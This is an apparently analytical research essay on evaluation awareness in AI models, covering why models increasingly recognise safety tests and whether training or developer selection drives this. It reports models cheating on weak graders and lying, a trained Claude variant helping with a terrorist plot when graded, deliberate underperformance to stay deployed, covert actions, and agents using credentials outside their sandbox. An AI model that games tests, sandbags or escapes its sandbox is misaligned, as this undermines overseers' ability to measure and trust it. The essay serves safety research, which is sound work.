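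Days earlier, peralice had written that models often keep cheating when they are obviously in a test. Fable 5.2 seems to be the first model in these experiments to respond strongly to that information. It cheated in only about 10% of rollouts on peralice's wider set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable grader, and peralice's impression is that it lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. If so, the honeypots make Fable 5.2 look better than it is, and a developer who chose between the two models on honeypot scores would partly be rewarding the ability to recognise tests.

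peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The before-and-after figures come from a single environment, chosen because an earlier experiment had suggested that this line would be the most revealing. The line also tells the model more than that it is in a test. It says that the test measures behaviour, which might work as a hint to behave well. A model that worked out for itself that it was in a test might conclude instead that the test measured skill, and cheat to get a better score.

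Other models have reacted to similar information in the opposite way. According to *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, telling Claude Opus 4.7 that safety researchers were about to review its response made it about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while the same prompt made Qwen3-235B 22 points more likely to refuse. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning. A forum's automated filter rejected the post under a rule against machine-written work, and its figures need replication before anyone relies on them. If they hold up, the same cue can help one model pass a safety test and make another fail it.

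An Anthropic experiment shows how training could make a model behave worse when it expects to be graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable training tasks they could find. The resulting model cheated freely on graded tasks. It refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, but helped if the researchers said its work would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. The model had learned to do whatever scores well when there is a grader. The case is artificial and extreme, but capability training on flawed tasks could push an ordinary model some distance in the same direction. A safety test would then penalise the models that were quickest to notice the grader.

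### Rollouts that happen to mention a test

Most of the remaining evidence comes from comparing rollouts in which a model mentions a test with rollouts in which it doesn't. The best-known example is the study by Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* summarises that study as concluding that awareness inflates the measured safety of open models.

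The comparison shows that the remarks and the refusals occur together, but it doesn't show that awareness causes refusals, because some prompts provoke both. A bare request for bomb-making instructions looks like a benchmark question, and nearly every model would refuse it whether or not it suspected a test. Adding a plausible story makes the request look more like real use and also makes it harder to refuse.

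Differences between prompts alone can produce a large gap in refusal rates. For example, in 100 rollouts on blatant prompts, a model might mention a test 20 times and refuse 98% of the time, whether or not it mentions one. In another 100 rollouts on subtle prompts, it might mention a test twice and refuse 60% of the time, again whether or not it mentions one. When the two sets are combined, the refusal rate is about 95% in rollouts that mention a test and about 77% in the others. Awareness appears to add about 17 points, even though it has no effect in this example.

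Comparing repeated attempts at the same prompt removes this problem. The Olmo 3 comparison on Fortress did this, and the association remained. Something within an attempt could still cause both the suspicion and the refusal. A model that happens to spend longer on the user's motives is more likely to suspect a test and to notice that the request is harmful. Comparisons within one model also don't show that competing models that are more suspicious would refuse more.

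### Six models that did worse in the test

OpenAI's direct comparison of models' conduct in a test and in real use contradicts the usual worry. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' results on a test about respecting warnings with the models' decisions in similar situations from real use. They examined long tasks in which an AI agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond.

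All six models respected the warnings less often in the test than in the real cases. Infobae reports that the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points and that the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7% of test rollouts, but in only 4.6 to 23.5% of the real cases.

The explanation seems to be what the agent thought was being tested. An agent that meets an unexpected warning in a file or a tool's output could reasonably suspect a prompt injection, text planted by an attacker to take control of the agent. It should ignore an injected instruction but obey a genuine warning. In rollouts where the agent correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. Where it thought the test was about resisting injections, it succeeded 22.8% of the time. The overall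 success rate was 46.1%.

At those rates, a group of rollouts that each settled on one of the two aims would need to choose correctly about 61% of the time to match the overall average, because a wrong choice lowers the group's result by more than a right one raises it.

These figures alone have the same weakness as the other comparisons between rollouts, since an easier scene might make both the aim and the right action more obvious. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also ran an experiment, in which telling the agent that it was in an evaluation produced no significant change. Success rose substantially when they told it the correct aim and fell when they told it the wrong one. This makes it much more likely that the agent's guess about the aim affects what it does, and may explain why peralice's line, which mentions behaviour, had such an effect on Fable 5.2.

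The comparison with real use is less certain. The test scenes only roughly match the real cases, and models may be more likely to follow a real warning because it fits its surroundings. The sample is also small, with six models from one company. Still, Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated a wrong aim, as their explanation predicts.

Choosing among these models by their test scores would favour those that guessed the test's aim correctly and those that respected warnings whatever they thought. Noticing the test wouldn't be enough to set a model apart, because nearly all of them noticed it much of the time. The choice would also partly favour real good conduct, since OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on the test also tended to behave better in real use.

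### How large is the advantage, and on which tests?

Recognition raises a model's score when the model can easily tell which answer the testers want and is inclined to give it. The wanted answer is usually obvious in honeypots, because few models would conclude that the testers want them to, for example, delete evidence. Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5.2 show an advantage from recognition on these tests, and the edits to reasoning in the 2025 paper suggest a similar effect for covert actions. When the wanted answer is ambiguous, as in OpenAI's test about warnings, recognition can lower the score.

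A model that recognises a test won't necessarily try to give the wanted answer. During capability training, o3 became much more aware of being tested without behaving better. Recognising a test may help a model pass only after safety training has taught it what good conduct looks like in such scenarios. If so, developer selection would do little to favour awareness among checkpoints from before that training.

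The best models already score so high on ordinary refusal tests that recognising a test can barely improve their results. In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.29% of plainly harmful single requests, compared with 98.22% for Sonnet 4. Even if awareness explained the whole difference, it would add only about one point, and a developer couldn't raise the score much further by choosing a more aware model. Awareness could make a larger difference among weaker models, which still fail these tests often.

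How strongly selection on honeypots favours models that recognise tests depends heavily on the pass mark. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves in 10% of the scenes it doesn't recognise, slightly above the highest rate in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment. A candidate that recognises 90% of scenes will then misbehave in 1% of all scenes, and one that recognises 80% will misbehave in 2%, so their average scores will be almost the same. But if the developer rejects any candidate that misbehaves even once in 100 independent scenes, the more aware candidate will pass 37% of the time and the other 13%. If the developer allows up to five incidents, both will pass at least 98% of the time, and selection will hardly favour either.

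It is also unclear whether the advantage is growing. Fable 5.2 responded to the line about a benchmark and Fable 5.1 barely did, but suppressing awareness changed behaviour less in Opus 4.5 than in the earlier Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's audit figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 don't settle this because, as cheema objects, the company doesn't report whether awareness made the model's choices better or worse, or by how much.

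## Does awareness vary enough between candidate models for selection to amplify it?

Even when a test favours models that recognise it, developers can select for awareness only if their candidates differ in it.

### What developers choose among

Checkpoints from one training run differ because training changed the weights between them. Repeated runs of the same recipe differ by chance, because each uses a different random seed, a number that sets random details such as the order of the training examples. Runs of different recipes also differ in their data, settings or graders, and successive generations of models differ in nearly everything.

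Developers choose among checkpoints. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a team that picked one late checkpoint by its benchmark results, then tested 22 averages of checkpoints against it. None was better on every test, so the team kept its first choice.

Developers also compare training recipes, though these often differ in only a setting or two. For Olmo 3's preference training, Ettinger and colleagues compared checkpoints trained with different settings by scoring them on benchmarks and running informal "vibe-tests".

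Choosing among seeds is less common. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that when the Olmo team fine-tuned the previous generation's 32B model, it tried five learning rates but ran only one extra seed, at the best rate. Training several large models is too expensive for most projects (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, *Signal and Noise*, 2025). Chance still affects the choice, because a developer who runs each recipe once can't tell a good recipe from a lucky run.

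According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models. Both explanations are meant to account for this gap between generations. But the gap doesn't show how much the candidates for Sonnet 4.5 differed from one another, because a developer building a new model doesn't usually choose between it and last year's.

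Researchers have measured evaluation awareness across model generations, checkpoints from a few training runs, and some finished models. No one seems to have published measurements for repeated training runs of the same recipe, or for the candidates that a company rejected.

### How much one choice can add

Suppose a developer tests N candidates and keeps the one with the best score. Let σ be the standard deviation of awareness among the candidates, and r the correlation between awareness and test score. If both are normally distributed, a candidate that scores z standard deviations above average has awareness r × σ × z above average, on average. The best of N candidates scores i(N) standard deviations above average, where i(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Therefore

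expected gain in awareness = i(N) × r × σ.

The factor i(N) grows slowly, from 0.56 for two candidates to 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. If σ is 1 percentage point and r is 0.3, choosing the best of ten adds about 0.5 points of awareness, and choosing the best of a hundred adds about 0.75.

During o3's capability training, the share of rollouts with remarks about alignment tests rose by 18.6 percentage points. For a developer to get the same increase by choosing one of ten candidate models, the standard deviation of that share across candidates would have to be about 12 points, even if the score used to choose between them tracked awareness perfectly. If the correlation between the score and awareness were 0.3, the standard deviation would have to be about 40 points.

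Neither spread is realistic for candidates that start near o3's early rate of 2%. If ten candidates average 2%, then however their rates are distributed, none can exceed 20%, and one can reach 20% only if the other nine never mention a test. So even a developer who deliberately picked the most aware of the ten could not reach o3's later rate of 20.6%.

Developers also choose models for reasons other than safety. Suppose they add up four uncorrelated scores with equal weight, and only the safety score correlates with awareness. The correlation between awareness and the total is then half of r, so the gain in the example falls from about 0.5 points to 0.23. The gain would be larger if awareness also correlated with better programming or mathematics scores, which is possible if thinking about graders helps on those tests.

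### How small the signal can be

As the previous section explained, a difference in awareness changes the test score by that difference multiplied by d, the effect of recognition on good conduct. In the study by Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, models mentioned a test in about 3 to 6% of rollouts and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those rollouts. Even if awareness causes that whole gap, an assumption that favors the selection explanation, a candidate that mentions tests in 6% of rollouts will refuse only 0.09 to 0.54 percentage points more often than an otherwise identical candidate that mentions them in 3%.

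A typical test can't measure such a small difference reliably. If a model refuses 80% of 1,000 independent prompts, the standard error of its score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 1.3 points,

and the standard error of the difference between two such models is about 1.8 points. To make a difference of 0.54 points twice as large as its standard error, the developer would need about 44,000 prompts per model. For a difference of 0.09 points, the number is about 1.6 million.

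A developer who keeps the higher-scoring candidate will still slightly favour the more aware one, even without noticing the difference, and small biases can add up over many choices.

Some models mention tests much more often, and Feng and colleagues found rates of up to 51.8%. The table repeats the calculation for two candidates with rates of 25% and 50%, using the same refusal gaps and 1,000-prompt test.

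| Awareness of the two candidates | Effect on refusal when aware | Difference in score | Chance that the more aware one scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 6% | 3 points | 0.09 points | 52% |
| 3% and 6% | 18 points | 0.54 points | 62% |
| 25% and 50% | 3 points | 0.75 points | 66% |
| 25% and 50% | 18 points | 4.5 points | 99% |

Selection can therefore be much stronger among models that already mention tests often, if the candidates differ widely and recognition has a large effect. Developers normally give both candidates the same prompts, which also reduces sampling error somewhat because a hard prompt tends to lower both scores.

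The difference can also favour the less aware candidate. In one comparison in *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, all the rollouts kept a remark about a test of the model's boundaries. Those that mentioned evaluation again afterwards refused 71.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the rest. This doesn't show that the later remarks reduced refusals, but it does mean we can't assume r is positive.

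### Luck in training

A larger test reduces sampling error but not the chance differences between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that, in a small fine-tuning project, changing only the seed produced roughly twice as much variance as sampling did.

The best measurements of such differences concern refusal. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took three pretraining runs of each of 25 recipes and gave every resulting model the same safety training with two seeds, producing 150 models of 1 billion parameters each. They measured how often each model failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get around a model's safeguards.

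A single model typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 percentage points, about as much as the recipes' averages differed from one another (a standard deviation of 3.5 points). Chang and colleagues compared pairs of recipes using one model from each. In 23.4% of these comparisons, the recipes ranked in the opposite order from their six-model averages.

The recipe explained 49% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse, the pretraining run 32%, and the seed of the later safety training 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. They imply that repeating only the safety training would make a model's refusal rate vary with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

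This helps to estimate r, the least certain number in the formula. If awareness affects the score only through d, and chance differences add a spread s, then

r = dσ / √(d²σ² + s²).

If σ is 1 point, d is 0.18 and s is 2 points, then r is about 0.09, and choosing the best of ten candidates adds only 0.14 points of awareness. The earlier value of 0.3 for r was therefore too high for candidates this similar. If σ is 10 points, r rises to 0.67 and the same choice adds about 10 points. When σ is small, doubling it roughly quadruples the gain, because awareness varies more between candidates and the score tracks it more closely.

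Reinforcement learning could produce a spread this large. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and they ran each training recipe four or five times. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the runs of one recipe ended between 0.25 and 0.36. A second recipe first trained the model on documents that approved of such cheating, and its runs ended between 0.37 and 0.55. These ranges suggest standard deviations of roughly 0.05 and 0.09, or 5 and 9 points on a 100-point scale.

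Runs that never learned to cheat showed no increase in misalignment. If a habit of thinking about tests likewise takes hold in only some runs, the candidates could differ widely in awareness. For example, if half of the runs end at 2% awareness and half at 20%, the standard deviation (σ) is 9 percentage points. Reinforcement learning would then have amplified small chance differences between runs into the variation that developers select from.

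Differences between finished models give a rough idea of how much awareness can vary between training recipes. Heidari and colleagues gave the same honesty prompts to six open models from four families. Their strict judge found signs of awareness, mostly weak hints, in between 0.17% and 6.1% of each model's outputs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points across the six. These models differ in size, data and developer, so one company's candidates for a single release are probably more alike on such prompts. Even with a σ of 2.4 points, picking the best of ten candidates would raise the awareness rate by only about 1.1 points at an r of 0.3.

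### Ups and downs in Olmo's run

The Olmo 3 checkpoints give some direct evidence of how much awareness varies within one training run. Each point on the two researchers' curves carries about as much information as 200 independent attempts, so the standard error at a rate of 15% is about 2.5 percentage points. A small dip on a single curve could therefore easily be sampling error.

The dips that the five benchmarks share are harder to explain by sampling error, because errors on different benchmarks should be unrelated. The shared dips suggest that the model's overall tendency to mention tests rose and fell between checkpoints. A judge that was stricter on some days could also cause them, if the researchers judged all of a checkpoint's rollouts at the same time.

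One could estimate this variation by removing the long-term trend from each curve, multiplying the remaining deviations on two benchmarks at each checkpoint, and averaging the products. The result estimates the variance the two benchmarks share, with independent sampling errors canceling out on average. Ten checkpoints would give only a rough figure, but anyone could calculate it from the transcripts in the project's public files.

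If variation within a run predicts variation between repeated runs, this figure could also substitute for retraining and take much less compute. Heineman and colleagues found such a link on capability benchmarks. They trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks whose scores varied most between these models usually also varied most across the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). This identifies the noisiest benchmarks but doesn't show that the two kinds of variation are equally large, and the models had gone through pretraining only. In reinforcement learning, one run may pick up a habit that another doesn't, so behavior could be very stable across the last few checkpoints of a run and still differ greatly between runs.

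### Choosing a late checkpoint

The steady rise in awareness along a run needs to be separated from these ups and downs. Suppose the rate rises in equal steps across ten checkpoints, from 2% to 20.6%, the rates early and late in o3's run. The average is 11.3%, so a developer who keeps the last checkpoint gets a model whose rate is 9.3 points above average. The calculation in the first section would attribute those 9.3 points to selection if it treated all ten checkpoints as candidates.

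It would be misleading to credit developer selection for the higher awareness of late checkpoints. Developers usually keep a late checkpoint because it solves more problems, and they planned to train for that long anyway. It is also more aware because the gradient raised awareness over the same period, and a developer who never looked at a safety test would have kept the same model.

Awareness and skill can be almost perfectly correlated along such a run even if neither affects the other. For developer selection, the relevant spread in awareness is therefore among candidates with similar amounts of training, or equivalently around the trend. Selection would contribute to the trend itself if a developer trained for longer than planned because of good safety results, but neither Olmo 3.1 nor o3 seems to be such a case.

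### How much the next generation keeps

Let h be the share of the chosen model's extra awareness that the next pool of candidates inherits on average. Animal breeders call this share heritability. The gain passed on is then

h × i(N) × r × σ.

No one has measured h for evaluation awareness, but the results for refusal show how much it could depend on what a developer reuses. If the next model is a fresh run of the same recipe, it should keep about 49% of the chosen model's difference from the average, because the recipe explains that share of the variance. If the developer reuses the pretrained model and repeats only the later training, the next model should keep about 81% (49% + 32%). If the developer continues training from the chosen weights, the new model starts with all of the difference, although further training may change it. If a company's candidate recipes are more alike than those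 25, the recipe would explain less of the variance, and a fresh run would keep less of the difference.

Chang and colleagues found an even sharper contrast in which prompts got past a model's safeguards. Two models built on the same pretrained model, with different seeds for safety training, had failure rates that correlated at 0.984 across prompts. With separate pretraining runs of the same recipe, the correlation was 0.811, barely above the 0.779 for models from different recipes. Rerunning the pretraining with its original seed gave only 0.844, because small differences in hardware calculations add up over a long run. If awareness behaves similarly, the particular cues that make one model suspect a test may pass to models built from its weights but mostly disappear when the developer pretrains a new model with the same recipe.

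Even with full inheritance, if σ stayed at 1 point and r at 0.3, selecting from ten candidates per round would take about 40 rounds to add 18.6 points. If each new pool kept only 49% of the previous gain, awareness would level off with the released model only about 0.9 points above the original average.

Growth would be faster if the spread increased with the average. Suppose average awareness starts at 2% with a σ of 1 point, and σ stays at half the average as it rises. With full inheritance and the same r, each round multiplies awareness by about 1.23, so it passes 20.6% in the twelfth round. A single release can include several rounds, since developers may compare candidates after each stage of training. But this growth depends on new variation in every round, which was also important in Eicher's simulation. It also depends on safety tests consistently favouring awareness, and the previous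 section's results make that doubtful.

### The missing experiment

The most informative experiment would be to take a published base model, repeat its later training ten times with the same recipe but different seeds, and measure awareness in all ten models with the same prompts and judge. The standard deviation across the ten, after subtracting sampling error, would estimate σ. Safety scores for the same models would give a first estimate of r, though it would be very uncertain with only ten models.

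Existing comparisons can't replace this. For example, Feng and colleagues found similar rates of remarks after Olmo's supervised fine-tuning and after DPO on two refusal benchmarks, whereas the two researchers had found a sharp fall on theirs. Feng and colleagues' error bars come from generating several sets of responses from the same weights, so they show how precisely the rate was measured for the released DPO checkpoint, but not whether a second run of DPO would have produced a similar rate.

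To measure heritability, researchers would need another round, in which they build successors from the most and least aware of the ten models, using each model's weights, training recipe or written output, and check how much of the difference in awareness survives. They would also need to measure how often the models recognize a test without writing that down. If the ten models differed only in how often they mention tests, the measured σ would exaggerate what a safety test can select for.

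Estimating σ by repeating pretraining would take a lot of compute. In an earlier study, ten pretraining runs of a 7-billion-parameter model each took about 15,000 hours of A100 GPU time, according to Chang and colleagues. Repeating only the later training of a small model would take much less, and large companies may already have suitable checkpoints from candidates they rejected. Ten runs would estimate σ to within roughly a quarter of its value, precise enough to distinguish a spread of 1 point from a spread of 10.

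## What does each explanation predict, and how have the predictions fared?

Until someone repeats the same training recipe with many random seeds, the evidence must come from models that companies trained for other purposes. These models help us choose between the explanations only where the explanations predict different things. The table compares the predictions of capability training, developer selection, and training on test-like data, meaning scenarios that developers add to the training data because a model did badly on an alignment test.

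| Observation | Capability training | Developer selection | Test-like training data | Tells them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise within one uninterrupted run | Yes, as training goes on | No | Only once such data enters | Yes |
| More training on the same tasks | More awareness | No change | More, if the tasks include such scenes | Partly |
| Developer ignores alignment tests | Rises anyway | No rise | No rise | Yes |
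| Developer removes test-like scenes | Little change | Little change | Falls | Yes |
| Developer picks candidates at random | Little change | Stops building up | Little change, if the data stay the same | Yes |
| Where awareness is highest | Wherever the model suspects a grader | On tests used for choosing | On tests that resemble the training scenes | Partly |
| Jump from one generation to the next | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: all three predict it |
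| Newer models are both more aware and better behaved in tests | Yes, if safety training also improved | Yes | Yes | No: all three predict it |
| More capable models are more aware | Yes | Yes, if they have more rounds of choosing behind them | Yes, if they have more such data behind them | No: all three predict it |

Outsiders usually see only finished models, so a steady rise in evaluation awareness during a long training run looks to them like a jump between generations. People often treat such jumps as a sign of selection, because developers choose between runs, but training gradients could also produce them.

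The prediction about where awareness is highest follows from the formula in the previous section. Choosing the best of N candidates adds i(N) × r × σ to awareness on the tests used for choosing. Suppose that awareness on some unused test has the same spread, correlates g with awareness on the used tests, and is otherwise unrelated to the score. The gain on the unused test is then

g × i(N) × r × σ.

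With ten candidates, an r of 0.3 and a σ of 10 percentage points, the gain is 4.6 points on the used tests and, if g is 0.6, 2.8 points on the unused one. If aware candidates suspect every kind of test equally, g is close to 1 and the difference nearly disappears. Finding equal awareness on used and unused tests would therefore not refute selection.

Training data that resembles certain tests would also make a model more likely to recognize those tests in particular. To distinguish this effect from developer selection, an outsider would need to know which tests a company used for selection and which ones its training data resembled, and companies rarely publish either.

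### Where Claude Sonnet 4.5's remarks came from

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes results from two outside testers comparing the model with earlier ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an early snapshot remarked on being tested 16.6% of the time in staged scenes, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research found unambiguous remarks 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. When AISI asked the snapshot to classify situations as tests or real use, it did about as well as earlier models. As in the o3 run, the model mentioned tests more often but was not measurably better at identifying them.

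The more useful evidence is where the remarks appeared during training. Anthropic summarised a large sample of the model's behaviour from the later stages, including the period when evaluation awareness emerged, and had another model search the summaries for signs of it. The remarks came largely from training environments about high-stakes alignment problems for AI agents. In one, the model wrote that it was being tested on whether it would falsify financial documents. Anthropic says it doesn't fully know where the habit came from, but expects that it is connected to harmlessness training, which the company had expanded to cover behaviours broadly similar to some of those it tested.

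Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reads the case the same way in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. He thinks Sonnet 4.5's awareness came mostly from alignment fine-tuning, whereas the rise in the o3 run came from capability training, and that the two may be different forms of awareness. He was speaking as an outsider and invited correction on the point about Sonnet. *where we are on evaluation awareness* goes further and lists training on evaluations as one of the general causes of the problem.

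The evidence best fits the explanation that the model's evaluation awareness came from test-like training data. Its remarks about being tested were concentrated in training scenes that resembled tests, and their rate rose most visibly on tests that resembled those scenes. Capability training may still have contributed. Anthropic found no such remarks in a small review of the model's transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, but o3 also made no remarks about alignment tests on engineering problems, even though its awareness rose during capability training.

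The choice of a final snapshot explains little of the jump. AISI's early snapshot already had the high rate, and Anthropic found no significant differences between the snapshots it shared with testers and the model it released. This doesn't rule out selection among earlier candidates or recipes.

It is also unclear why Anthropic widened its harmlessness training. The company may have added the new environments because its earlier models had done badly in staged scenes about blackmail and sabotage. If so, the case would support both explanations. If Anthropic had planned the expansion anyway, the case would support the gradient explanation, although the gradients would be from alignment training.

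### Removing the suspected cause

Claude Opus 4.5 came closer to an experiment, because Anthropic tried to reduce awareness by keeping honeypot-like scenes out of its training.

Anthropic still wanted the model to reason carefully about ethics, so its training data included requests from users whose problems had a convenient but unethical solution. The model learned to discuss these problems, but the data included no staged scenarios in which the model could act on them itself.

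After an early dip, awareness climbed back to about Sonnet 4.5's level. If honeypot-like scenes were the only cause, it should have fallen and stayed low. Hobbhahn counts the rebound as evidence that awareness emerges by default, since two different training procedures produced about the same level.

That conclusion is too strong for one comparison. The models differed in more than the removed scenes, and something else in Opus 4.5's training could have raised awareness by as much as the removal lowered it. Removing the honeypot-like scenes might have prevented a much larger rise, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell what Opus 4.5's rate would have been with them left in.

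Opus 4.5's training also included the material on users' motives that Anthropic now suspects. Anthropic found related signs when researchers had the model write the user's next message in a transcript. In transcripts from staged scenes, the model sometimes wrote, as the user, that this was a test, and in rare cases it wrote instructions for grading the conversation. It did much the same with training environments about users' well-being, which are very different from honeypots. These messages show what the model associates with a transcript, not necessarily what it considered when it acted. But they suggest that a model can associate data with tests even after developers have removed everything that looks to them like a honeypot.

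Opus 4.5 is therefore evidence against a narrow version of the data explanation, in which only copies of the tests matter. It supports the gradient explanation in a broad sense, because the rate rose between an early snapshot and a later one. It doesn't show that capability training caused the rise, because alignment training continued over the same period. Selection can explain such a rise only if staff repeatedly chose among branches of the run, and Anthropic mentions no such choices.

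### Filtering out the remarks

In the Olmo models, much of the evaluation awareness came from imitating examples that contained remarks about tests. Apollo Research and OpenAI prevented this kind of imitation in their study of training models not to scheme, but Hobbhahn found that awareness still rose.

*Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the study, describes the training steps. The researchers started from the finished o3 and o4-mini and wrote a set of rules against deception, up to a page long. They collected rollouts with these rules in the prompt and kept those in which the model behaved honestly and gave the rules as its reason. They also discarded rollouts that mentioned a test. They then trained the models to imitate the remaining reasoning and actions without the rules in the prompt. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on similar scenes and rewarded only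 the model's actions, not its reasoning.

The models ended up remarking on alignment tests in about 5% of rollouts, at least double o3's starting rate. Training on examples with no remarks should push the rate towards zero on similar prompts, according to the formula for imitation in the section on Olmo. So either the filter missed something or the rise came from elsewhere in the training.

Both are possible. When measuring awareness, the researchers counted only clear statements, such as the model saying it was being tested for honesty, and left out vaguer remarks about a simulation. If the filter also removed only clear statements, the vaguer remarks stayed in the training examples.

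Reinforcement learning is the more likely source. In the training scenes, a model could finish its task only by secretly breaking a rule, and it earned the reward by declining and saying so. Training also included nearly identical scenes that the model could finish honestly, which kept it from learning to decline everything. A model that suspected a test of honesty could guess which action would earn the reward, so training would strengthen the suspicion along with the action. The speaker in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* also thinks that training probably reinforced recognition of the test. Filtering the text removed remarks about being tested, but training on these scenes rewarded the same suspicion again.

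The result therefore supports the view that gradients from test-like data produce evaluation awareness. It gives weaker support to Hobbhahn's view that awareness rises by default, because these tasks were about honesty. Developer selection played no obvious part, since the researchers chose examples rather than models.

The same talk compares this increase with the tenfold one in the o3 run and concludes that ordinary capability training is much worse. The absolute increase was larger in the o3 run, but that run was long and Hobbhahn describes the anti-scheming run as very small, so the figures don't show which kind of training adds more awareness per step.

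The study also shows how selection could favour awareness that training has just added. On 26 kinds of test scenes, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Any developer comparing o3 before and after training would keep the later version, along with its higher awareness. Stated awareness can't account for most of the improvement. Mentions of a test appear in only about 5% of the trained model's rollouts, so even if every one of those rollouts would otherwise have contained a covert action, stated awareness would explain at most about 5 points of the 12.6-point drop. Unstated awareness could explain more. The developer would mostly be selecting for real improvement, and would also get higher awareness because the same training produced both.

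### Is awareness rising from release to release?

When the same tester measures successive models, evaluation awareness mostly increases, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the test. From Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.5, AISI's rate rose tenfold and Apollo's about 2.6-fold. Rates for the same model also differ between tests. Apollo's rate for Opus 4.1 was nearly 14 times AISI's. For the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, Hobbhahn recalls remarks about being tested in 1 or 2% of cases, while *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations* reports up to 33% on one version of a test for deliberate underperformance.

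Two measures of the same model's evaluation awareness sometimes give opposite results. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, but data from Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, showed the opposite. Anthropic thinks the Petri result is wrong. The company's summary lists "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" alongside improvements over Opus 4.7 on most measures of alignment.

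The newest Claude models continue the rise. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. The two count as one case because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

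Anthropic's internal measure of how often awareness of a test shapes a model's choice also rose, to 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 from 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema explains, an investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. The percentages are the share of transcripts scoring 6 or more, and aren't comparable with counts of remarks. A transcript in which the model recognised the test but carried on as usual would score lower, so the figure could rise because models notice more tests or because they more often act on what they notice.

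Behavior in one of Anthropic's tests improved greatly over the same releases. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running an agent safely, and most of the tasks were impossible without escaping it. According to Help Net Security, Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Selection predicts that awareness and scores will rise together, but so do the other explanations. Opus 5.5 used outside files or credentials in only 3.3% of scenarios, about a sixth of Mythos 5.1's rate, although the two models had almost the same internal awareness score, so something other than awareness made the difference between those two.

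*where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo saw its highest rates of stated awareness so far in Meta's model Muse Spark. In its reasoning, Muse Spark named Apollo and METR, another testing organisation, and called some scenes "classic alignment honeypots". It also took covert actions and deliberately underperformed so that it would still be deployed. Recognising the tests did not make it pass them, so a developer selecting models by those scores would have had little reason to favour its awareness. Any versions Meta rejected could have done even worse, but nothing is publicly known about them.

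*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, found evaluation awareness in several leading Chinese models. Kimi K2.6 scored 60%. High awareness therefore isn't confined to American companies, but one measurement can't show how fast it rose. If Chinese developers paid no attention to alignment tests, high awareness in their models would be good evidence against selection. To draw that conclusion, we would need to know how they choose their models and to rule out copying, which is how Olmo picked up DeepSeek-R1's remarks. Olmo is the better-documented case, because its awareness rate rose during reinforcement learning and its developer's records show little selection by safety results.

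### Why the trend can't settle the matter

Between two releases, a company usually changes everything at once. It trains a larger model for longer, on newer text with more discussion of AI testing in it. It revises its alignment data, compares more candidates and rewrites its tests. The change in measured awareness is then

capability training + test-like data + developer selection + change in the test.

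Each new release adds one observation and four unknown quantities, so a longer series of releases doesn't help separate training from selection. An increase from 3% to 15% could come entirely from training, entirely from selection, or from any mixture of the two.

An S-shaped rise in awareness across release dates wouldn't distinguish the two explanations either, because a rare habit grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off in both the toy model of reinforcement learning and the pass-or-fail model of developer selection.

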